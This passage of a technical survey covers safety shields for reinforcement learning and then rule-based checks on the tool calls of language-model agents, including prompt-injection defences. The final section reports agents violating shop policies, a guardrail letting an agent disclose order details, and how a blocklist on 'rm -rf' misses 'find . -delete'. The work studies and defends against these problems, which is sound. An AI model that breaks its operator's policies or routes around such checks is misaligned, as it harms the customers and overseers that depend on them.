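These results don't establish a general ranking, because both tasks were small and the goal lay in the middle of the safe set. A penalty that pushed the agent away from the edge therefore also pushed it towards the goal. Penalties can do harm when the best route passes close to danger. In Markgraf and colleagues' task of finding the shortest path around obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the reward of A2C, an on-policy algorithm. Penalties also did harm in the larger grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested.

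It is also unclear which kind of replacement is better. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management in which a fallback controller did better than random replacement, but they think random replacement may do better in other cases.

### Better masks for continuous actions

Masking did poorly on the drone task partly because the mask was crude. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrank the range of actions to fit a safe range with the same centre. If a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way but only angles up to 10 degrees are safe, this mask divides every angle by three. If the safe angles run from 2 degrees left to 10 degrees right, the car can steer only 2 degrees either way, because the masked range must stay centred on zero.

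Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks that can use more of the safe set:

- The ray mask moves each proposal along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. In the steering example, the centre is 4 degrees right. A proposal of 24 degrees right is 20 degrees from this centre, out of a possible 26 in that direction. The safe set extends 6 degrees in the same direction, so the executed angle is 4 + 6 × 20/26 ≈ 8.6 degrees.
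- The generator mask describes the safe actions as a zonotope, the shape with a centre and generators introduced earlier. The agent chooses a weight between −1 and 1 for each generator, and every combination of weights gives a safe action.
- The distributional mask sets the policy's probability to zero outside the safe set, as masking does for a finite list.

The researchers trained PPO with each mask, with random replacement, and without protection, using ten random seeds. The table shows the average return of the trained agents.

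| Task | Unprotected | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal around an obstacle | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Drone in two dimensions | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone in three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

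(The printed reward formula for the drones can give only positive numbers, so those scores are useful only for comparing the methods.)

Masking did much better than replacement on the first and last tasks, and about equally well on the drones. This suggests that masking's weak result in the earlier benchmark was partly due to the simple mask. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks have an advantage when the safe set is not too small. The safe set covered about 70% of the actions in the first task but only 25% to 28% in the drone tasks. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern, because the permitted set covered only about 8% of its actions. However, its power limit was the same in every state, so the agent may have learned it more easily.

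The walking robot's results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than unprotected training on this task, so the researchers left it out.

All three masks work only if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't drive straight ahead, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and these masks can't represent both.

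These newer experiments don't replace the original benchmark, because Stolz and colleagues didn't test projection, while Markgraf and colleagues tested only projection. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* still cited replacement as the best performer in late 2025. For a finite list of actions, masking is simple and avoids the question of which action to record. For continuous actions, the ray and generator masks now look at least as good as random replacement when the system can compute a suitable safe set. If the system can find only one safe action in time, it has to use a fallback.

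### Whether learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, under suitable conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply when a shield changes the agent's actions.

The environment and the shield together form a larger environment, in which each state combines a state of the original environment with a state of the shield. A shield that acts before the agent chooses removes some of the available actions, while one that acts afterwards changes what some actions do. In both cases the larger environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges in every such process also converges with the shield in place.

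The first of the argument's two main conditions is that the agent can observe the shield's state. In the water tank example, the agent can't open the valve if it closed one second ago, because the shield keeps it closed. An agent that saw only the water level would see the same action have different results in what looked like the same state. The agent doesn't need this information if the environment's current state already determines what the shield will do.

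The second condition is that the rule for choosing replacements stays fixed. The shield can choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the proposed action, but the rule that sets those probabilities can't change over time. A shield that updates its model during training, as some in the previous section do, doesn't meet this condition unless the agent's state includes what the shield has learned.

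Even when both conditions hold, the agent converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. A penalty changes the reward, so it can change which policy is best. The standard convergence proofs mostly cover agents that store a separate value for each state and action. Agents based on neural networks generally have no convergence guarantee, with or without a shield.

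### Removing the shield after training

Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on whether or not the agent is penalized for rejected actions, because neither approach ensures that it learns to act safely without the shield. If there is no penalty, the agent never has to learn to avoid those actions, because the shield always corrects them. A penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will never choose one.

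*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this with the two-player Snake game. The rewards encouraged the agent to take risks to cut off the other snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The strict training shield blocked moves with a collision risk above 1%, and the lenient one those above 50%. In the last two rows, the agent also lost 100 points for every blocked move.

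| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agents that had trained with a shield won far fewer games than the one that had trained without. Penalties reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The paper suggests this is because the penalty comes when the agent chooses a risky move, several steps before any collision. An unshielded agent experiences the collision, so it may more easily learn the connection between the move and the collision.

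The Snake agents had no chance to adapt after losing their shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* reports what happens when agents keep training. Agents in six grid tasks trained for 5,000 episodes. Some had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either all at once or gradually, with the probability of applying the shield falling from 1 to 0. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks.

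| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents that lost their shield gradually ended up much safer than those that had never had one. As the shield faded, they occasionally experienced the consequences of unsafe actions while still being protected most of the time. They therefore learned partly from real violations, which a shield is meant to prevent.

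Adding a filter only after training can also make a controller perform worse. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone with a controller that had trained without its safety filter. The drone followed the intended path poorly because the controller hadn't learned how the filter would respond. Such controllers can also repeatedly steer toward a limit and be corrected by the filter, which makes the motion jerky. A controller that had trained with the filter flew the drone more smoothly and followed the path better.

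Removing the shield ends the formal guarantee, no matter how few violations follow, unless engineers verify the trained network itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* recommends removal mainly when the shield is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

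## What verification costs and how much it covers

A shield that stays on after training has to work at every step, and someone had to compute it in the first place. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the shield's coverage, meaning the states, time span, disturbances and requirements for which its guarantee holds. Calling a car "provably safe" means little until someone fills in all four. For the BMW tested in Munich, they are:

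- **States:** every state from which the software has a verified fail-safe trajectory.
- **Time span:** unlimited, because each fail-safe trajectory ends where the car can remain safe.
- **Disturbances:** anything that other road users may legally do.
- **Requirements:** one, that the car never causes a collision.

The requirements being verified often limit coverage the most. Most requirements in the research that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed were for a system to stay near a target state, or to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. Traffic rules require more than this, such as waiting at a red light.

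Verification takes computing time in advance, computing time at each step, and human effort, and it lowers performance when the check rejects safe actions. Reducing one of these four burdens usually increases another or reduces coverage. For example, the online shield for Snake saved hours of advance computing but did not check for collisions beyond its look-ahead. The train's stopping formula is quick to evaluate, but people had to prove it.

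In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a theorem prover that checked all eight of their proofs about a highway car in about three minutes. Writing the model, working out the safe distances and finding the invariants took much longer, though AI that writes proofs could reduce that work.

### How fast the games grow

Solving a shield game takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game itself can grow very quickly.

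One reason is that a short formula can require a very large automaton. Suppose a light must come on exactly ten steps after every alarm. The automaton has to record which of the last ten steps had an alarm, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possibilities. A delay of thirty steps gives more than a billion, although the formula is only twenty symbols longer.

A larger environment also multiplies the number of states. The game for one water tank had 600 ordinary states, so a game for two such tanks has 600² = 360,000, and a game for three has 216 million. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that shields built from automata suit only small, discrete state spaces.

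Allowing requirements to refer to numbers widens the coverage but takes more computation. The method of Rodríguez and colleagues has to work out which combinations of true and false comparisons the agent can still choose from after each move by the environment. Three comparisons give 2³ = 8 combinations, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of combinations. Only three of those sets can occur in their example with *x* and *y*, but a brute-force search would have to test all 256. A fourth comparison would raise the number of sets to 65,536.

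### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the counterpart of the game algorithm for systems that move continuously rather than through a finite list of states. It finds every state from which the worst disturbances can force a failure, whatever the controller does.

Each state *x* has a value *V*(*x*), the smallest distance to failure that the system will reach under the best control and the worst disturbances. If *V* is zero or negative, the controller cannot guarantee that the system will avoid failure. For the car near the cliff, *V* is the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance. At 30 metres per second, *V* is 3 metres when the car is 78 metres from the edge. It is −65 metres when the car is 10 metres from the edge, even though the car is still on solid ground.

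Few systems have such a simple formula, so a program normally computes *V* numerically. It starts with the current distance to failure and works backwards in time using the equation

∂*V*/∂*t* + max<sub>*u*</sub> min<sub>*d*</sub> ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) = 0

where *f* is the rate at which the state changes under control *u* and disturbance *d*, and ∇*V* is the slope of *V*. The maximum and minimum make the controller and the disturbance opponents, as in a shield game. After each time step the program keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so a failure at any moment counts.

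The program stores *V* on a grid, so the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension and four bytes per cell, four dimensions need 10⁸ cells, or 0.4 gigabytes, and six need 10¹² cells, or 4 terabytes. A car's position, direction and speed already make four dimensions, and a drone in free flight has twelve. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four.

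Below that limit, computation has become much faster. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card. It solved a four-dimensional pursuit game in 16 milliseconds with 31 cells per dimension and in 222 milliseconds with 51, while an existing library took 150 milliseconds and 3.9 seconds on the same card. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing a reachable set and then leave it fixed, but a robot can now recompute a small one whenever the wind or the obstacles change.

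However, the growth rate hasn't changed. Going from 31 to 51 cells per dimension made the grid 7.3 times larger and the computation 13.5 times longer, partly because smaller cells require shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen write that they "only move the constants".

A grid also only approximates *V*. With default settings, the new solver's unsafe set in the four-dimensional game was about 7% smaller than the older library's, because the programs differed in how they handled the edges of the grid and smoothed the solution. With matching settings, the results agreed to within 0.6%. An unsafe set that is too small makes the check unsound, so a careful designer would add a margin.

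### Enclosing sets: sound but cautious

Set-based reachability encloses the possible states in simple shapes, such as zonotopes, and needs no grid. If the motion is linear, moving a zonotope with *m* generators one step ahead in *n* dimensions takes about *n*²*m* multiplications, or only 7,200 for 12 dimensions and 50 generators. Krasowski and colleagues report that for most kinds of shape, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of dimensions.

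The shape that encloses the reachable states may also contain states the system can't reach. Suppose a program encloses states in upright squares, and the system's motion rotates the set of states by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright square that contains a rotated square is √2 times as wide, so the enclosure grows by that factor at every step. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the enclosing square is 16 times as wide.

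Zonotopes can rotate without growing, but disturbances keep adding generators, and merging generators to save time requires enlarging the zonotope. The final comparison can also take a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues needed their invariant set as a list of inequalities, and found that the conversion took too much computation for systems with many dimensions.

Barrier functions also shift computation to before the agent runs. The quadratic program solved at each step takes polynomial time, but finding a suitable function *h* beforehand can take time exponential in the number of dimensions.

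### Learned values: scalable but unproved

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns *V*. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that training picks random states and times, measures how badly the network violates the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The amount of computation depends mainly on how complicated *V* is, which makes problems with many more dimensions feasible.

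*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. In a racing task, each observation contained more than 16,000 numbers. The learned filter worked on new tracks without retraining and avoided collisions on a physical radio-controlled car.

Learning has therefore raised the limit on what engineers can compute from about four dimensions to dozens, but it hasn't done the same for what they can prove. A network's error can be small at the sampled states and large between them. If the network assigns a positive value to a lost state, the check will pass an unsafe action. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that these methods yield only approximate invariant sets and no formal guarantee. Even the approximation can be hard to get right. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive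 Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* describes DeepReach as inefficient with data and poor at handling complex dynamics in many dimensions.

Some researchers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network towards an unsafe set that is larger than the true one. This should make missed dangers rarer, but it doesn't prove that the network has matched the larger set everywhere.

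### Making the problem smaller

The simplest way to reduce the computation a proof needs is to leave things out of the safety model, as the Pac-Man shield left out the coins. For machines, engineers often use a model with few dimensions and add a disturbance large enough to cover the difference between the model and the real machine. They can then test whether the model allows all the behavior recorded from the machine. But a larger disturbance causes the verifier to reject more safe actions, and the recordings may not include the worst case.

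Splitting the requirement into parts, each with its own shield, can also reduce the number of states. Three unconnected water tanks need three shields with 600 states each, or 1,800 in total, while a single shield for all three would need 216 million. Separate shields stop working if the tanks share a pump that can fill only one at a time. When two tanks run low together, one shield allows only "fill the first" and the other allows only "fill the second", so no action satisfies both.

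Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, have a method for resolving such conflicts. They compute a small shield for each basic requirement in advance and combine the relevant ones during operation:

1. Keep only the actions that every relevant shield allows.
2. Remove any state that has no action left, and any action that could lead to a removed state. Repeat until nothing changes.

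The second step is the familiar game algorithm, but it runs faster because the small shields have already ruled out many actions. Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch for all the requirements together.

The method is designed for requirements that change while the agent is working. A simulated robot crosses unknown terrain and sees only a small square around itself. On the coarsest grid the square has 400 cells, and any of them may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would mean solving 2<sup>400</sup> games. Preparing one small shield per cell instead took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest.

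During operation, combining the shields took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. This was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time, and the speedup was largest on the finest grid. It is still slow for a robot whose model assumes a new decision every tenth of a second.

The robot also needs a safe way to change shields, because an obstacle may come into view just as it moves. Each shield therefore treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle. If the new shield has no safe action at the robot's position, the robot keeps using the old one. The old shield still works because the obstacles don't move, but it confines the robot to the area it had already seen. It could also be used while the new shield is being computed. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations, though the robot sometimes got stuck. A finer grid would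 make the shield more permissive but would take longer to compute.

### Verifying the network once

All these checks have to run for as long as the agent does. The alternative is to prove, once, that the trained network never chooses an action the check would reject. If π(*s*) is the network's choice in state *s*, the condition is

φ(*s*, π(*s*)) = 1 for every state *s* in the invariant set

The induction from the first section then applies without any check during operation, and the guarantee has no time limit.

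Prebet and colleagues introduce the idea with a simplified car that must keep its position *p* above zero. A network sets the velocity *v* directly, at least once every *T* seconds. The check passes *v* if *p* + *Tv* > 0, so a verifier has to show that the network's output satisfies this inequality for every positive *p*.

This example also shows why further learning voids the proof. Suppose *T* is one second and the network has learned *v* = −0.9*p*. Then *p* + *v* = 0.1*p*, which is always positive, so the network passes. If more training changes the factor from −0.9 to −1.01, the sum becomes −0.01*p* and the network fails for every *p*. The proof doesn't apply to the retrained network because it now computes a different function. A check on single actions doesn't have this problem.

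For the real case study, Prebet and colleagues trained a network to follow another car on a highway by braking, keeping its speed or accelerating. They derived the condition from their KeYmaera X proof and gave it to a verifier that can list every region of inputs in which a network fails.

The first network failed in 14,917 regions, which took 3.6 hours to find. In ordinary simulated traffic, the other drivers rarely braked hard, so the network hadn't learned to allow for it. In 1,000 test runs where the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop, the network crashed 996 times. When either a shield or a monitor with a fallback corrected its actions, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

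The researchers trained a second network with more emergency stops. They limited it to two layers of 16 neurons because the computation needed for this kind of verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. It never crashed in 1,000 test runs with a braking leader, but the verifier found 11,059 regions where it failed. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking leader.

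So far, the method has been more useful for finding faults than for certifying this kind of controller. It also exposed differences between the model and the simulator. In the simulator's original setup, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. The researchers had to train their networks with a different setting before the proof could apply. A few of the later crashes happened even when the car braked fully, and these disappeared when the simulator used shorter time steps.

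### Shielding only where the network fails

A network that fails verification in some regions may still be provably safe everywhere else. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses this to switch the shield on only in the regions that fail.

The researchers trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs that would make it act unsafely. When the same agents were measured again, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials can easily include no collisions. A full shield prevented all the collisions. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but had to check every one, so the agents took 31 to 40 times as long to compute their decisions.

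The hybrid method first divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. A verifier then tries to prove that the network is safe in each of those regions, and any region it can't prove safe is treated as unsafe. This left about 60,000 small unsafe regions in Particle World. Searching them all at every step would take up much of the time saved, so the program merges neighbouring regions. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds time but doesn't reduce safety.

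In Particle World, the shield then ran on 29% to 45% of the steps, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 21. Verifying each network took about two hours on a computing cluster, and the researchers would have to repeat the verification after any further training. The slowdowns are large partly because the shield had to enforce 1,000 formulas and the baseline was a network that needs very little computing.

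In the second task, where a robot navigated without a map, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification to save time, so the regions without a shield were only probably safe. The result therefore doesn't show how much the slowdown would fall with a hard guarantee.

### The methods side by side

The first table shows what each method covers when its assumptions hold, and the second shows what it costs.

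| Method | States | Time span | Disturbances | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a game | a finite list | unlimited | anything the model allows | safety formulas in temporal logic |
| Formula from a proof | all values that satisfy the invariant | unlimited | within the bounds in the proof | those that people have proved |
| Hamilton–Jacobi grid | up to about four dimensions | the period computed, or unlimited if the values settle | bounded | avoiding unsafe states, or reaching a goal while doing so |
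| Set-based reachability | many dimensions | the plan, or unlimited with a safe end state | bounded | avoiding unsafe states, or reaching a goal while doing so |
| Barrier function | the set where *h* ≥ 0 | unlimited | bounded | staying in a safe set, sometimes with deadlines |
| Learned reachability | up to 80 dimensions in tests | no formal guarantee | no formal guarantee | no formal guarantee |
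| Verified network | the invariant set | unlimited, until retraining | as in the underlying proof | as in the underlying proof |
| Verification-guided shield | verified regions, plus those the shield covers | as for the shield, until retraining | as for the shield | as for the shield |

| Method | Computing beforehand | Computing at each step | Human effort | Needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
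| Shield from a game | can grow exponentially with the formula and the number of variables | looking up a table | writing the formula and the model | few, if the model is precise |
| Formula from a proof | minutes in the highway example | evaluating a formula | high | depends on the formula |
| Hamilton–Jacobi grid | exponential in the number of dimensions | looking up a value, or recomputing a small grid | writing the equations of motion | few on a fine grid |
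| Set-based reachability | finding a safe end state or invariant set | polynomial for most shapes | moderate | more as the enclosure grows |
| Barrier function | finding *h*, possibly exponential | often a quadratic program | high if *h* is hard to find | depends on *h* |
| Learned reachability | training a network | evaluating a network | moderate | varies, and higher with cautious training |
| Verified network | hours, exponential in the size of the network | none beyond the network | high | none, but the network may fail |
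| Verification-guided shield | about two hours per network in Particle World | finding the region, and sometimes running the shield | as for the shield, plus a property to verify | none in verified regions |

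## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To cancel a booking, for example, it writes the name of a software tool, such as "cancel reservation", and arguments like the reservation number. A separate program reads this text and runs the tool. An action check can examine the call before the tool runs, as a shield checks a policy's action before a robot executes it.

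*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* describes an early check of this kind, aimed at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The system compares each proposed action with written security rules and raises an error if the action would break one. It doesn't try to detect the hidden instructions.

### Contracts and records instead of physics

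Tool calls have no equations of motion, so the check needs other information. It can use the arguments of the proposed call, the record of past calls and their results, and a contract for each tool. A contract consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. In an example from He and colleagues, the contract for a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation number. The contracts serve as the safety model, so a proof based on a contract applies only if the tool does what the contract states.

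Tool calls are easier to check than physical actions in one respect. The agent can almost always decline to make a call, such as one that issues a refund, so the check rarely has to cover many future steps. The exceptions are calls that create an obligation, such as opening a file that must later be closed.

But the check runs before the tool returns anything, and other people can change the data between calls. If a rule requires the agent to confirm that a flight hasn't left before cancelling the ticket, an hour-old confirmation may still satisfy the rule after the flight has left.

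Narrow tools are also much easier to cover with rules than tools whose calls can do many different things. The arguments of a refund tool completely describe its effect, whereas the argument of a command-line tool is a program. A rule that blocks commands containing "rm -rf" would not block "find . -delete", which also deletes files.

### Rules about a single call

The simplest rules apply to each call separately. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy engine that works this way, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The engine runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools and denies every call that no rule permits. Customers write the rules in a language called Cedar.

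AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two example rules for refunds. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A "forbid" always overrides a "permit", so it doesn't matter which rule is listed first. The agent can refund $300 on a month-old order, but not on a four-month-old one.

Rules can also use facts about the customer. In another of AWS's examples, a bulk discount requires "Platinum" status and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the language model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its call, so the rule has to limit that number.

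Cedar has no loops and no memory, so a program can translate a set of rules into formulas and check them for mistakes. It can find a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" and so never permits anything, or one that applies to orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items and so permits everything. It can also compare two versions of a rule. Suppose the old version denied bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and the new one denies them only when the order exceeds 200 items. The new version permits more even though it adds a condition, since a bulk discount on 73 limited-edition items used to be denied and is now allowed.

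The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, which is a form of masking.

Cedar alone can't enforce the earlier refund rule, "no refund before identity is verified", because it returns the same decision for the same request, whatever the agent did before.

### Rules about earlier calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a more flexible rule format. Each rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and a list of responses. When the agent proposes an action that matches the trigger, the predicates test the action, the user's request and the current state. They can also depend on earlier steps. If the rule applies, the system can stop the agent or have the model plan a corrective action.

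Such a system protects only against what its rules describe. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replayed recorded runs through AgentSpec with three default rules, which covered destructive file deletion, sending data out through web requests, and access to system files. None of these rules checked for the kinds of failures in the recordings, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal.

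AWS extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the agent may sell shares only if someone has approved, within the past hour, a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock.

Small differences in such rules matter because agents can make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an example with a $5,000 limit on transfers. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, makes it deny the third.

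Dogwood's rules also cannot be checked with Cedar's automated analysis, which searches for contradictions and gaps. The engine allows 25 such rules, each with up to three history operators, and no rule can look back more than 24 hours.

The caller supplies the session number, and a new session starts with an empty record. The approval rule still works, because the engine denies a sale that has no approval on record. But the tallies used to limit the number or total value of calls restart from zero. Rules that require an earlier event are therefore more reliable than rules that count earlier events.

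### Checking a call against stored data

The agent's record doesn't always contain the information needed to check a rule. For example, deciding whether a customer may see an order requires knowing who owns the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that can look this up. Its rules combine terms such as "before", "after" and "never" with read-only queries of the data behind the tools.

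One of their rules concerns a shop's customer-service agent. Before the agent opens an order, it must have searched for the customer by email address, the search must have found someone, and that person must own the order. The last condition prevents the problem in the earlier refund example, where verifying Alice allowed a refund to Bob.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into a single formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether formulas about numbers and text can be true, decides whether the extended record satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, Agent-C blocks the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can back up to the tool's name and have the model write something else from there. Commercial providers don't expose enough of the model for this, so Agent-C has to ask again from the start. If the attempts run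 out, the model receives an error message and no tool runs.

Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions, but without Agent-C it tried to refund a credit card order to the customer's PayPal account. When Agent-C was used, it blocked this refund. However, the printed formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool would have to check that.

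Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact a shop or an airline. Conformance, which measures how well agents kept to the rules, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. A sound check guarantees full conformance with the rules it enforces, so the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation, is more informative. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. With a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, it roughly doubled on the shop tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%. Given these increases, at least some of the blocked agents must have found a permitted way to finish.

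### Rules about where a value came from

Two identical tool calls can differ in safety depending on where their arguments came from. For example, a transfer to an account is fine if the user typed the account number, but not if the number came from an attacker's email. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) bases its check on this difference in source.

ActGov describes each proposed call with a fixed list of labels, such as whether the call sends data out, where its arguments came from, and whether the user still has to approve an earlier step. Ordinary code fills in the labels it can read directly from the call or the record. A language model fills in those that depend on the meaning of a text, but must choose from a fixed list of values.

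Because the number of possible label combinations is finite, a solver can check the rules before the system uses them. It searches for a combination that the rules allow but that breaks a security requirement. If it finds one, a language model revises the rules, and the search starts again. Once no such combination remains, the rules stay fixed, and the system applies them to each call without a solver.

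On the benchmark AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. On the older AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded with ActGov. ActGov also made the agents less useful, to a degree that varied by model. On AgentDyn tasks without an attack, Qwen3.6-flash completed two thirds with or without ActGov, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%.

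The rules worked much less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied their AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of the tasks. With two competing defences, no attacks succeeded on AgentDyn and no tasks were completed. These are extreme cases of a check that is safe but too conservative to be useful.

ActGov's proof covers the rules but not the labels. If the language model labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the rules can correctly allow a harmful transfer. A robot's check has the same weakness when a neural network misreads a camera image.

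The table compares what each system's rules can refer to.

| System | Rules can refer to | Who or what decides | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | the call's arguments and the user's identity | fixed rules, with formal analysis beforehand | the call fails |
| Dogwood | the same, plus earlier calls in the session | fixed rules, without formal analysis | the call fails |
| AgentSpec | the user's request, the state, the action and earlier steps | predicate functions | the agent stops or plans a correction |
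| Agent-C | arguments, earlier calls and stored data | a solver, at every call | the model tries again, then gets an error |
| ActGov | a fixed list of labels, including where arguments came from | fixed rules, with formal analysis beforehand | the call fails |

### When a language model does the judging

Other guardrails use a second language model to judge each call, like the Anthropic classifier described in the first section. In one of Kamath and colleagues' test cases, a guardrail of this kind, DynaGuard, let an agent open an order and disclose its details to a customer who hadn't identified herself.

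A judge built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same problems. He et al. tested NeMo Guardrails with such a judge on 50 airline tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations both with and without the judge.

A system can also use formal logic and still offer no guarantee. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) has a language model turn each user's instruction into rules, which a logic program then enforces. This saves people from writing rules for every task, but the rules can fail to capture what the user asked for. For the paper's example instruction, "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the printed rules require the agent to know the balance and the user to confirm, but they don't require the balance to be above $1,000. With $800 in the account, the check would still allow the transfer once the user confirmed.

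On 144 simulated tasks, RefineAct reduced the share with a safety failure from 77% to 39% and raised the average helpfulness score from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The paper is inconsistent about which of two models the agent used, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model. Agents corrected 68% of the actions that RefineAct blocked. They corrected 95% in software development, where the missing step was usually obvious, and 51% in tasks with smart-home devices and robots.

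If an agent fails to correct an action within the allowed attempts, RefineAct generally lets the agent's last proposal through, so the induction behind the other guarantees doesn't apply.

### The verifier tax

An agent whose tool calls are blocked may be safe but still fail its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 2,970 runs on τ-bench. The runs used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements: an agent working alone, an agent with a planner and a verifier, and the second arrangement with the airline's or shop's policy added to the verifier's instructions. Each run used the same model for every role.

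For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. (The paper also describes this figure as a share of runs.) But the safe success rate was close to zero almost everywhere:

| Model and tasks | No verifier | With planner and verifier | With planner, verifier and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
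| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Runs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax".

The safe success rates in the table were just as low without the verifier, so the verifier didn't lower them. Both models had trouble with the tasks themselves. The agents completed 21.3% of their tasks, safely or not, in runs with no errors or rejections, and only slightly fewer, 18.7%, in runs where a rejection by the verifier was the only problem.

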